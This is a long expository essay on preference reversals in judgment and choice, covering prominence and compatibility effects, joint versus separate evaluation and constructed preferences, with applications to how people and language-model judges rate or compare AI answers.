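If people want a choice they can defend, having to defend it should strengthen the effect. Selart (1996), in *Structure Compatibility and Restructuring in Judgment and Choice*, tested this with medical treatments scored from 0 to 100 on effectiveness and pain relief. Forty students first matched pairs of treatments, and their answers gave effectiveness 1.89 times the weight of pain relief. In three further experiments, other students chose between treatments or rated them. The less effective treatment offered slightly more pain relief than the 1.89 ratio required to offset its lower effectiveness, so it should have come out ahead. In one pair, for example, one treatment scored 41 for effectiveness and 36 for pain relief, and the other scored 36 and 46.

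Some students expected their answers to remain confidential. Others expected a class to discuss their answers and had to justify them in writing. In two of the experiments, they did this after every answer. In the last experiment, all the students answered as if they were physicians. The students generally preferred the more effective treatment, but being held accountable had no reliable effect on how often they did. This is evidence against the idea that people choose with an audience in mind, though Selart concedes that the manipulation may have been too weak. People may still want a good reason for their own satisfaction.

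Another explanation is strategy compatibility. According to *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (Fischer and Hawkins, 1993), people who have to give a qualitative answer, such as which option is better, are encouraged to reason qualitatively, for example by checking which option wins on the most important attribute. Having to give a quantity encourages them to weigh the attributes against each other. Strategy compatibility therefore predicts the prominence effect, in which the most important attribute counts for more, in qualitative tasks generally compared with quantitative ones. Fischer and Hawkins found roughly that. The option that was better on the most important attribute did best when people chose or judged how strongly they preferred one option to another, and worst when they matched or named a sum of money as good as the option. Ratings fell in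 between.

Some experiments find as much prominence in ratings as in choices, which is a problem for this explanation because a rating is a number. In *The Judgment-Choice Discrepancy*, Montgomery, Selart and colleagues (1994) gave 72 students eight problems, including a Swedish version of the road-safety problem in which 100 million kronor more would save 100 more lives. Each problem had four options, two that were equally attractive in a pilot study and two variations on those. Depending on the condition, students chose the option that was better on the prominent attribute 61% to 71% of the time, and gave it the highest rating 58% to 71% of the time. The equally attractive alternative got between 15% and 29%. The study therefore replicated the effect in choice but found no difference between choosing and rating.

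Montgomery and colleagues suspected that people who see options side by side may quietly choose one and then rate it higher, so they used four options to discourage this. Selart, Boe and Gärling's first experiment addresses this concern more convincingly because their students rated one treatment at a time. In one group, effectiveness had 1.85 times the weight of pain relief in matching and 4.25 times in ratings. These figures are rough because the group had only 16 students, and four of them were dropped because their ratings didn't yield a usable ratio. Even so, the students seem to have given effectiveness more weight in ratings than in matching, without seeing another treatment alongside the one they were rating.

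Selart's explanation, structure compatibility, fits ratings better. In matching, a person is given one difference, say 15 points of pain relief, and has to supply another that offsets it, so she has to compare the two. In choosing and rating, she already has all the numbers and only has to express a preference, so she can concentrate on the most important attribute. Ratings should therefore also give that attribute more weight than matching does, as they did in Fischer and Hawkins's results. The studies differ on whether ratings give it less weight than choices do, but Montgomery and colleagues' study had only twelve students in each condition and could easily have missed a modest difference.

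Fischer, Carmon and colleagues (1999), in *Goal-based construction of preferences*, later proposed that the prominent attribute gets more weight when people's goal is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal. On this account, it matters less whether the answer is a number. They report strong support from three studies and extend the effect to other methods that decision analysts use, including one that finds a matching value through choices.

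Scale compatibility also predicts a gap between choice and matching, but not always in the same direction as the prominence effect. When people fill in the cost of a road program, they answer in dollars, so cost should gain weight and lives should lose it, as the prominence effect also implies. The two predictions conflict when people fill in the more important attribute, because scale compatibility then gives that attribute extra weight in matching. Fischer and Hawkins report that, for options without risk, the prominence effect was much stronger than scale compatibility. Selart, Boe and Gärling's matching data show signs of both effects. When students filled in effectiveness, it had 1.49 or 3.47 times the weight of pain relief, depending on which treatment had the blank. When they filled in pain relief, the ratio was 1.35 or 1.86. Answering in the units of effectiveness apparently raised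 its weight, though even 3.47 is below the 4.25 from the ratings.

Another possible explanation is that people give more weight to attributes that are easy to compare when they choose between options. In *Attribute-task compatibility as a determinant of consumer preference reversals*, Nowlis and Simonson (1997) argue that price matters more when shoppers compare brands directly, and that brand name matters more when they judge each brand separately, because it is hard to compare but meaningful alone. For a shopper who cares more about brand than price, this predicts the opposite of the prominence effect. The explanation may well be true of shopping, but it doesn't account for the road-safety result, because deaths and costs are both numbers that are easy to compare.

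### When the effect weakens

In Selart's experiments, the prominence effect was weaker when treatments differed by only 5 points in effectiveness than when they differed by 40. It disappeared in one case, when students chose between treatments 5 points apart and the less effective one had been given a larger advantage in pain relief. That treatment scored 36 for effectiveness and 50 for pain relief, and the other scored 41 and 36. Structure compatibility predicts this weakening, assuming that small differences lead people to compare the difference on one attribute with the difference on the other, as they do in matching.

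Part of this effect has a simpler explanation. In one of the widely spaced pairs, the first treatment scored 41 for effectiveness and 1 for pain relief, and the second scored 1 and 78. Selart applied the average ratio from matching, where the differences were never larger than 25 points, and calculated that the second treatment should be slightly better. But a treatment that scores 1 out of 100 for effectiveness hardly treats the disease, and a sensible patient might refuse it however much pain it relieved. So the students who chose the first treatment weren't necessarily ignoring pain relief.

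People also rely less on the prominent attribute when one option is plainly better than another or lies between two extremes, according to *Preference Construction under Prominence* (Evangelidis, 2015). Either relation gives people another reason to pick that option, which fits Slovic's idea that people look for reasons when they choose.

### Paying for safer treatments

The attribute that gains weight in choice is often moral, as in the road-safety problem. *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* (Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2022) studied such decisions with 1,217 members of the Swedish public and 126 experts from an international society for health priorities. In one scenario, about 1,000 cancer patients would die within a year without treatment. One treatment cost 1,000,000 kronor per patient and killed 1% of patients immediately. The other killed nobody, and participants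 filled in the cost that would make the two equally attractive. A second scenario involved slipped discs and replaced the risk of death with a 2% risk of paralysis.

Suppose a participant writes 1,200,000 kronor for the safe cancer treatment. She is willing to spend another 200,000 kronor on each of 1,000 patients to prevent ten deaths, or 20 million kronor per death prevented. After some unrelated questions, she sees both treatments again, with her own figure filled in, and has to choose between them. If she is indifferent, she might choose either.

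| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer cancer treatment | 90% | 81% |
| Chose the safer treatment for slipped discs | 94% | 86% |

Experts with experience setting health priorities gave almost the same answers as the other experts. Professional experience may reduce the effect a little, but most experts still chose safety at the price they had called a fair exchange.

These percentages are easy to overinterpret. An indifferent person can consistently choose the safer treatment every time, since she has to break the tie somehow. If her figure is even slightly too low, she should choose the safer treatment, and it might be too low because she started from the 1,000,000 kronor printed beside the blank and didn't move far enough. Persson and colleagues think a biased valuation is unlikely but can't rule it out. They also accept that their study shows how common the effect is but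 not how large, and they suggest asking how much more the safer treatment would have to cost before people stopped choosing it. The road-safety problem avoids this difficulty because the matching answers there implied a definite preference for the cheaper program.

The safer treatments also removed the risk entirely, which people find especially attractive. Persson and colleagues suggest that the effect might be weaker if the risks were 1% and 2%.

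The table omits many of the Swedish participants because Persson and colleagues excluded anyone who priced the safe treatment no higher than the risky one. This removed 46% of the public in the cancer scenario and 31% in the other. Taken literally, those answers place no value on avoiding death or paralysis, but Persson and colleagues think most of them were protests against having to put a price on health. Only 15% and 10% of the experts were excluded.

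### Does choosing or matching distort the answer?

Persson and colleagues think the error lies in choosing. Money spent on a safer treatment can't be spent on anything else, so part of what is given up is other patients' health. A chooser can easily picture the ten people who would die on the operating table, but not the people the same money would have helped elsewhere. When matching, she at least has to consider how much the extra safety is worth. If she then gives little attention to cost when choosing, she will approve spending that she would reject after seeing what else the money could buy. Persson and colleagues recommend structured procedures that lay out the advantages of the rejected option before anyone decides.

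The first argument against matching comes from the protest answers. Any ordinary number in the blank implies a price for a life. A person who believes that a government should not let 70 people die to save $43 million can express that by choosing Program X. In the matching task, she has to either invent a price she doesn't believe in or give a protest answer. Her choice therefore reflects her values more faithfully, because the trade-off in her matching response comes from the question. This objection is weaker for people who accept that safety can cost too much, as ministries and hospitals have to.

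Arguments like these are hard to settle when nobody knows what the person really values. In *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002) therefore told people what to value. They asked 80 business students to act for a company that sells ski trips. Bars showed how much each of five attributes, such as price, slope quality and the chance of good snow, mattered to the company. After some training, the students chose among sets of three trips, rated single trips and matched pairs, and they earned more the closer their answers came to the company's values. A second study, with 60 students, used more complicated values.

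| Error in the weight given to the most important attribute | Choice | Rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | −7% | −9% | +46% |
| Second study | −9% | −21% | +23% |

Only the matching errors were statistically significant. Huber and colleagues had expected choice to overweight the most important attribute but found no sign of it. Matching overweighted that attribute, which scale compatibility predicts because the students did their matching on it in both studies. In the first study, an attribute that should have carried 36% of the total weight carried about 53%. The students also found matching the hardest task and were least confident in their answers to it in the first study.

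This is the clearest failure to find the prominence effect, and Huber and colleagues offer three reasons for it. Their trips had five attributes where most earlier studies had used two, the bars kept every attribute in view, and the students were applying someone else's values instead of working out their own. The last reason is probably the most important. If people can apply given weights without exaggerating the largest, the exaggeration in other studies probably arises earlier, when people are deciding how much each attribute matters to them. An experiment that supplies the weights can't test whether people go wrong at that stage.

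The results weaken the case for treating matching as the neutral measure. People who fill in a dollar figure for a road program probably give dollars too much weight, so the 4% who favored the safer program is likely to understate its support. The 67% who favored it when choosing isn't necessarily correct either, because choices can have a different bias. When the business students chose, they put too much weight on the difference between a poor and a middling level of an attribute, by 39% in the first study and 30% in the second. Matching showed no significant error of this kind.

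Matching reproduced the company's weights very well, except for the attribute that people filled in. Huber and colleagues conclude that employees who put a dollar value on two health benefits will tend to undervalue both but get their relative worth about right. A ministry could use the same approach to compare two safety measures, but it would not know how much to spend on either.

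## Judging options side by side or one at a time

Most of the reversals described so far occur when the form of the answer changes, for instance from a choice to a price. Preferences can also reverse when the form of the answer stays the same and only the number of options shown changes. In joint evaluation, people judge two or more options side by side, while in separate evaluation they judge each option alone.

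Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, had 116 students in Chicago imagine that they were music majors looking for a second-hand music dictionary and planning to spend between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and said how much they would pay for each. Others read that the shop had only one music dictionary and priced that one. Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, gives the average prices:

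| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both | $19 | $27 |
| Students who saw one | $24 | $20 |

The $4 gap among students who saw only one dictionary could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the change between the two conditions almost certainly isn't (p < 0.001).

### Attributes that are hard to judge alone

Hsee's explanation is that a student who sees only one dictionary doesn't know whether 20,000 entries is a lot, but she knows that a torn cover is a defect. Once she sees a dictionary with half as many entries, she can judge the number. According to the evaluability hypothesis, attributes that are hard to judge alone therefore count for more in joint evaluation, and those that are easy to judge alone count for more in separate evaluation.

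An attribute can be hard to judge even if everyone understands it. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the example of a traveler who hears that a hotel room costs $50 but doesn't know what rooms usually cost in that country. They also had 294 students each rate one university applicant from 0 to 10 based on a score from an unfamiliar test. With no other information, students gave an average rating of 5.1 to an applicant who scored 1,100 and 5.8 to one who scored 1,400. When students knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, the average ratings were 3.0 and 8.3.

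If the hypothesis is right, giving people this kind of information should also stop a reversal. Hsee tested this with two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion. All 202 students read that less distortion meant better sound, but only some read that most players fell between 0.002% and 0.012%. The average prices they offered were:

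| | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| No range given, saw both | $228 | $204 |
| No range given, saw one | $212 | $256 |
| Range given, saw both | $222 | $186 |
| Range given, saw one | $222 | $177 |

Without the range, students preferred the better-sounding player only when they saw both. With it, they preferred that player either way.

Scale compatibility can't explain these reversals, because the students answered in dollars throughout. The prominence effect doesn't explain them either, because it concerns a difference between choosing and matching, and people see both options in each of those tasks. Hsee and colleagues therefore distinguish the evaluation scale (the form of the answer) from the evaluation mode (joint or separate).

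Many experiments change both whether people see options together or one at a time and whether they compare or rate them. In one of the first studies of joint and separate evaluation, people considered ways to settle a dispute with a neighbor. When they compared two settlements, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbor more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. The switch from comparing to rating might have contributed to this reversal. The dictionary and CD player experiments avoid this problem.

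In Slovic and colleagues' experiment with delayed payments, by contrast, ratings given one at a time agreed closely with choices, possibly because each student rated a series of payments and could compare each with the ones before it. Hsee and colleagues regard this as partly joint evaluation, and consider evaluation fully separate only when each person sees a single option. Someone who rates hundreds of AI answers in a row is probably also comparing them with earlier ones. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences …* proposes that people who have to name a price also compare the option with what similar goods cost elsewhere, which makes them less sensitive to the other options on offer.

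Joint evaluation sometimes gives the clearly better answer. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more than 31 intact pieces plus a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one, which included the same 24 pieces and whose broken pieces could be thrown away. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018), a blog post about examples collected by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, includes a harder case. One candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanor conviction, while the other would create 1,000 jobs and has a clean record. The first does better in joint evaluation and the second in separate evaluation. Voters could reasonably disagree about whether jobs or a clean record should count for more, so neither mode is obviously correct.

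### Choosing one option and rejecting the other

A questioner who shows two options side by side can ask which to take or which to turn down. Someone who prefers one option should reject the other, so the share of people who choose an option and the share who reject it should add to 100%. In 1993, the psychologist Eldar Shafir reported that they sometimes don't. In his best-known problem, people imagine serving on a jury that must give one parent sole custody of a child. One parent is unremarkable in every respect. The other has a high income and a very close relationship with the child, but travels a lot for work and has minor health problems. Some participants decided which parent to award custody to, and others decided which parent to deny it. For the second parent, the two shares added to 119%.

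Shafir attributed the result to a form of compatibility. People look for strengths when they choose and weaknesses when they reject, and the second parent has more of both.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known experiments in several countries, gave the custody problem to thousands of people. FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, a record of replication attempts, lists this as a failed replication with a small effect in the opposite direction. In *Accentuation and compatibility*, Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021) repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two problems showed the original pattern, two showed the opposite and four showed no effect.

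Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, reply that the descriptions had aged. When they had people rate the parents' traits, some that had once seemed neutral, such as average working hours, now seemed good. They used these ratings to pick traits for two new versions. In the first, 71% of the people awarding custody gave it to the parent with strong merits and faults, and 57% of those denying custody denied it to the same parent, for a total of 128%. In the second, the total was 119%. Careless answers could have raised the share denying custody in the first version from the expected 29% towards 50%, but not to 57%.

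The effect is probably real for options that researchers carefully designed with strong merits and faults. The replications suggest that it depends too much on the details for us to assume it will appear elsewhere. It could still matter for AI feedback, because preference datasets label the losing answer "rejected" even when annotators only picked the better one. If annotators were asked which answer to reject, a brilliant answer with one bad mistake might lose more often.

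### People rating and comparing the same AI answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings and comparisons of the same answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open language model. Online workers rated single answers from 1 to 7, while other workers saw pairs and either picked the better answer or called the two equal. The researchers then turned the ratings into comparisons by counting the higher-rated answer as the winner. They also had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, do both tasks.

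| | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% | 42% |
| A tie in one format only | 45% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

People's ratings and comparisons gave different results on nearly 60% of pairs, but most of these disagreements involved a tie. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same answer about two thirds of the time.

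Some of the human disagreement must come from differences between people, since thirteen workers did the ratings and thirteen others did the comparisons. Individual raters can also change their minds. The two sets of human verdicts matched on 41% of pairs, not much more than the roughly 33% expected if they were unrelated, which suggests that many pairs were too close for anyone to judge reliably. Consistent with this, the average gap between the two answers' ratings was 1.58 points when both formats picked the same winner and 1.28 when they picked opposite winners. Differences between people can't explain GPT-3.5's disagreement between formats, but its verdicts often showed no clear preference. Its comparison counted as a tie whenever swapping the two answers changed its verdict.

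Bansal and colleagues also ran a test similar to Hsee's, in which annotators rated both answers in a pair side by side on the same 1–7 scale. These ratings disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, so the switch from giving a number to making a choice doesn't seem to be the main cause of disagreement between ratings and choices. But two rounds of separate ratings would also disagree on some pairs, so 58% overstates the effect of seeing the answers together.

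It is less clear which features mattered more in each format. Length made no visible difference. In comparisons, preferred answers were as long on average as rejected ones, and ratings did not rise with length. Bansal and colleagues write in their abstract that people rated denser answers higher but favored accuracy in comparisons, yet one of their examples shows roughly the opposite. It asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling that followed a long list of rules. Two of the three people comparing the answers preferred the denser one, and one of them called the other answer "kind of boring". Raters mostly gave the denser answer a 2 and the other a 4, because the denser one broke so many rules.

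This example fits the evaluability hypothesis. A rater can check one answer against a list of rules without seeing another, but may not notice that it is dull until a livelier one is next to it. But this is only one example, and the study did not measure how easy each feature was to judge alone.

### Language models as judges

Language models now do much of this judging, and researchers can test them by changing one feature of an answer at a time. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open models judge pairs of chatbot answers, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts. Rewriting turned the losing answer into the winner in about 35% of comparisons, but in only about 9% of cases when the judges scored each answer alone. All three styles had about the same effect.

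A switch isn't necessarily a mistake, since a more confident answer may be more pleasant to read. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran a second test with formatting rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and told the judges to consider only those rules. When both answers followed every rule and differed only in style, judges who scored them separately gave them equal scores 85% to 93% of the time. Judges who compared them declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although they had that option. When one answer broke one or two rules but sounded assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, while separate scores stayed about as accurate as before.

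A judge's scores can also be hard to sway because it gives almost every answer the same score. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested twelve judge models on answers that GPT-4 had already compared. On a five-point scale, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored GPT-4's preferred answer strictly higher only 50.1% of the time, but at least as high 92.6% of the time, so it tied the two answers in about 42% of cases and contradicted GPT-4 in about 7%. In Tripathi and colleagues' test, separate scores did distinguish answers that broke the rules from answers that followed them, so their stability there wasn't just a lack of sensitivity, though it might be when answers differ more subtly in quality.

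Coarse rating scales explain some of the conflict between scores and comparisons. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that a Llama model's scores conflicted with its comparisons in 23.3% of pairs, including pairs where only one format gave a tie. They then had the model score on a finer scale and averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. Two answers that would both have received a 4 might now get 4.2 and 3.8. This change and a better way of breaking ties in comparisons reduced conflicts to 14.9% of pairs.

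Comparisons can also produce a winner when the judge has almost no basis for one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the average scores that two small OpenAI models gave to paired answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten. Yet when the models compared the same answers repeatedly, they picked winners and often changed their pick. The order of the options matters too. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models compared passages by their relevance to a search, and about 24% to 45% of verdicts flipped when the passages swapped places.

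These judges are all weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the exact rates may be out of date.

### Are comparisons more reliable?

The usual argument for comparisons is that people agree more when they make them, partly because they don't need to share an idea of what counts as a 4 out of 5. The best evidence comes from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each type of painting. The experts rated each painting from 1 to 5 and also compared paintings in pairs. On a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, the rankings from comparisons scored 0.795 and those from ratings 0.697. Differences between people can't explain this gap, because the same experts did both tasks. Comparisons did better on 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and aesthetic quality, and the advantage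 remained when Zhao and colleagues equalized the number of judgments. They cite a similar result for translations from *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025).

Some of this advantage may come from the five-point scale, which can't put 50 paintings in order without many ties. Ratings also record how good an expert thinks each painting is, which a preference between two paintings doesn't show. People's ratings can also agree very closely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI answers, and the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.967.

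Agreement also doesn't show that people are judging what they care about. People who see only one set of dinnerware might all agree that the broken pieces make it worse, and so all undervalue the larger set. Tripathi and colleagues' judges could agree perfectly in their comparisons if they all favored the assertive answer. To find out which format is more accurate, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on the judgments themselves. Joint evaluation does better by such a standard in the dinnerware experiment, where the larger set contains everything in the smaller one, but separate evaluation does better in the formatting experiment, where a program can check the rules.

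Evaluability explains how both results can be true. Seeing two options together draws attention to differences that are hard to judge alone, which helps if those differences matter but does harm otherwise. An annotator comparing two AI answers may notice a wrong dose of medicine only because the other answer gives a different one, but she may also start to prefer the answer that sounds more confident. A chatbot user will usually see only one answer. She may never notice that it could have sounded more confident, but a wrong dose would harm her even without a second answer to compare.

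## Constructed preferences and which answer should count

Researchers could judge the formats in the dinnerware and formatting experiments by an outside standard, but they have no such standard for Marta's raffle tickets. Before asking whether her choice or her prices come closer to the truth about her preferences, we need some idea of what that truth consists of, and psychologists and economists disagree about that.

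### Three views of what lies behind an answer

On the stable view, Marta had a ranking of the tickets before she reached the stall, and each question measures it with some error. Tversky and colleagues compare this classical theory to weighing an object. According to *Constructing Stable Preferences*, market researchers assume something similar when they ask shoppers to trade one product feature against another. The error can be systematic. A question about prices could be off in the same direction for everyone, just as a thermometer can read two degrees too high every time.

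On the discovered view, Marta has a ranking but doesn't fully know it yet. Charles Plott, who had tried with David Grether to discredit the early reversal experiments, proposed this view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He held that people learn what they want through reflection and practice. Their first answers to an unfamiliar question may be full of mistakes, but with enough experience and high enough stakes, their choices come to reflect stable underlying preferences. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, point out that reversals would then be errors in stating preferences and wouldn't contradict standard theory.

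If preferences are constructed, Marta had no ranking of the tickets until the stallholder asked. Slovic argues that people facing important, complex or unfamiliar options put an answer together on the spot rather than reading it off a "master list". They do this perhaps by adjusting from an anchor, relying on the most important attribute or ignoring whatever the options have in common. He credits this idea to Payne, Bettman and Johnson, whose "adaptive decision maker" switches methods depending on the task and the time available. In 1980, Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein had written about "labile" values, which change easily with the way someone asks about them.

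Slovic opens his review with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, and another calls them as they are. The third, who illustrates the view that preferences are constructed, insists that pitches "ain't nothing till I call them".

The views lead to different predictions:

| | Asking again | Experience with feedback | Familiar goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Answers vary around one ranking | The ranking stays the same | Somewhat less error |
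| Discovered | Little improvement without feedback | Formats come to agree on the person's own ranking | Few reversals, because people have already learned what they like |
| Constructed | Each format can give steady answers that conflict with another format's | People may become consistent, but where they settle depends on what happened along the way | Few reversals, because people remember an earlier answer |

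### Repetition, feedback and familiar goods

Repeated trials are evidence against the simplest version of the view that preferences are stable, in which people have one ranking and report it with random error. When people chose between the same bets and valued them many times, many gave consistent answers within each task, but their choices and valuations implied opposite rankings. Random error wouldn't produce that pattern. A biased measurement of a stable ranking could, but then someone has to decide which task is biased, and there is no third measure that everyone trusts.

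The discovered view gives feedback a larger role. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) ran an online experiment in which this view was true by design. Over 10 or 20 rounds, 646 people spent a budget on bread and invented fruits. Each fruit had a fixed value to each participant, who saw only a rough guess at that value until buying one. Participants changed their minds about which goods they preferred mostly in the early rounds, as the view predicts. They also left some fruits untried and ended up too pessimistic about those, because they bought fruits they had overestimated and learned the real value, but avoided fruits they had underestimated.

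The experimenters assigned the preferences, so the results can't show that real tastes work the same way. But they do show that stable answers are weak evidence that people have discovered what they like, because people also stop changing their minds when they stop trying new things.

Experiments with real preferences have had mixed results. Delaney and colleagues cite one in which repeated gambling decisions became more consistent with expected utility theory only when people saw the results. Slovic notes that two groups of economists finally eliminated preference reversals by combining repetition and feedback with harsh penalties for inconsistency. But in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Sugden (2024) recalls that when he and several colleagues tested Plott's hypothesis, violations of the theory often persisted despite repeated, paid experience, sometimes in markets.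 Braga and Starmer distinguish institutional learning, such as learning how an auction works, from value learning, in which people learn about their own tastes. When inconsistencies disappear, people may have done only the first kind of learning.

Markets can also create preferences. In *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, Tufano (2008) had 200 students taste a mixture of vinegar and Lucozade, a sweet energy drink, then randomly assigned them to 32 small markets. In each of six rounds, students stated the payment they would need to drink another 60 ml. The middle figure in each market became the price, and those who had asked for less drank the mixture and received that price.

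If the students were discovering how much they disliked the drink, the average bid should have stayed about the same from one market to the next, since chance had decided who went where. If they were taking their cue from the price, each student would move some fraction θ of the way towards it:

new bid = old bid + θ × (last price − old bid).

With θ at one half, a student who asked for £1 and saw a price of 60p would ask for 80p next time. Bids would then converge within each market and could drift apart between markets, which is what happened. In the first round, differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in bids, about what chance alone would produce. By the sixth, they accounted for 57%. Students' bids had become more like those of others in their own market and less like those of students in other markets who had tasted the same drink.

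A mix of vinegar and Lucozade has no normal price, so the students had unusually little else to judge by. Tufano also mentions another experiment that found no significant effect of this kind. Still, the result is a reason not to treat convergence as proof that people have found their true preferences.

Familiar goods don't help much in telling the views apart, because all three predict few reversals for someone choosing her usual coffee. Delaney and colleagues review research suggesting that people are fairly good at predicting how much they will enjoy familiar, immediate experiences. Even a new and lasting taste is ambiguous, because someone who comes to like olives after ten attempts could have either discovered a preference or acquired one, a distinction Chapman and Gneezy (2024) make.

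The view that preferences are constructed is most convincing where people have little experience and no prompt feedback. In one experiment Slovic describes, people compared an improvement in air quality with a computer upgrade, and 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. When choosing, people look for reasons, and the reasons for clean air are nobler, whereas pricing makes them think of what computers cost. Another experiment tracked how long people looked at the payoffs and probabilities of bets on a screen. People whose preferences reversed had spent a larger share of their time on payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while those who stayed consistent showed little difference. This is what we would expect if people build each answer from whatever the question leads them to look at, though the same shift in attention could also distort a report of an existing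 preference.

Each of the three views is probably right about some decisions. The stable view is a reasonable approximation for things people buy every week, and the discovered view for things they can easily try. A reward model trained on questions about both, and on moral dilemmas, would combine answers that differ considerably as evidence of what people prefer.

### Imprecise and incomplete preferences

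One position in between is that Marta has only a rough idea of what the long shot is worth to her, say between $5 and $13. Butler and Loomes (2007), in *Imprecision as an Account of the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, tried to measure this imprecision and found that it could account for two opposite patterns of reversal, one of them apparently new. On this account, a preference exists before the question is asked but is too vague to determine the answer, and the format influences which part of the range a person reports.

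The difficulty is that the range would have to be very wide. In that repeated experiment, the average value people stated for the long shot was nearly three times the value their choices implied. If both figures lie within one imprecise valuation, it is hard to say how this differs from having no value for the bet in mind.

Preferences can also be incomplete, so that for some pairs a person neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. Adding a small bonus to one option helps distinguish incompleteness from indifference. If Marta were indifferent between the tickets, an extra dollar on either would make her prefer that one. If she has no ranking, she could still be unable to choose after the stallholder adds the dollar.

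Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, take reversals as evidence that preferences are incomplete. They count someone as preferring A to B only if the attraction to A lasts for a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes in context. Marta's attraction to the likely win doesn't survive a change of question, so by their definition she has no preference between the tickets. This conclusion depends partly on how one defines "preference". As they acknowledge, a theorist can keep preferences complete by using the word only for choices, and some have done so.

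Their paper also describes models designed to leave some pairs unranked. Suppose one option ranks above another only if it does at least as well on two of three criteria and isn't 2 or more points behind on the remaining one. An option scoring 1, 1 and 0 beats one scoring 0, 0 and 2 on the first two criteria, but it is 2 points behind on the third. The second option leads on only one criterion, so neither ranks above the other. Researchers can look for such gaps in people's preferences too, for instance by letting people say that two options are incomparable, or by seeing whether they will pay a little to put off the decision.

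### Why constructed does not mean arbitrary

Even if people make up their preferences while answering, the answers still have value, because people draw on concerns they already have. Someone who picks clean air over a computer had those concerns before anyone asked, and would probably still have them if she had priced the computer higher. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values. If so, the reasons may well be more durable than the resulting ranking.

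Most comparisons also give the same result in every format. Almost anyone would choose a 90% chance of $10 over a 10% chance of $10, and would also put a higher price on it. An irrelevant number can affect how much people will pay, which makes the level of their valuations partly arbitrary. But once that number is fixed, their choices can still be orderly, with valuations that make sense relative to one another. This pattern is known as coherent arbitrariness.

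Some ways of constructing a preference are better than others. A patient who picks a treatment after thinking about what she wants from the next ten years has constructed her preference better than one who reacts to the first number on the page. Slovic quotes a proposal by Gregory, Lichtenstein and himself that people who design surveys on environmental values should see themselves as architects helping to build "a defensible expression of value", and not as archaeologists uncovering one. Questioners who help build preferences have a responsibility they wouldn't have if those preferences were already stable. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whose work Slovic discusses, draws this conclusion for informed consent. If patients form their preferences during the consultation, a doctor can't respect those preferences just by standing back. The way she presents the options helps form them, so she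 has to take part knowingly, without dominating.

### A student who stands by both answers

The question of which answer should count is hardest when the person sees nothing wrong with either. In May 1968, Sarah Lichtenstein spent half an hour interviewing a student about two bets; Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein* includes an audio excerpt. The transcript published by Lichtenstein and Slovic gives the bets and what he had bid for them on three occasions:

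| | Chance to win | Chance to lose | His bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11 in 36 to win 1,600 points | 25 in 36 to lose 150 points | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B | 35 in 36 to win 400 points | 1 in 36 to lose 100 points | 400, 400, 400 |

The bets are worth about 385 and 386 points on average. He chose Bet B all three times. Before raising the conflict, Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, and he said "Yeah."

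Of the eleven students interviewed about their reversals in the third early gambling experiment, two refused to change their answers even after hearing how a money pump worked. Suppose a student does the same. He understands that his bids and choices rank the bets differently, but says both express how he feels.

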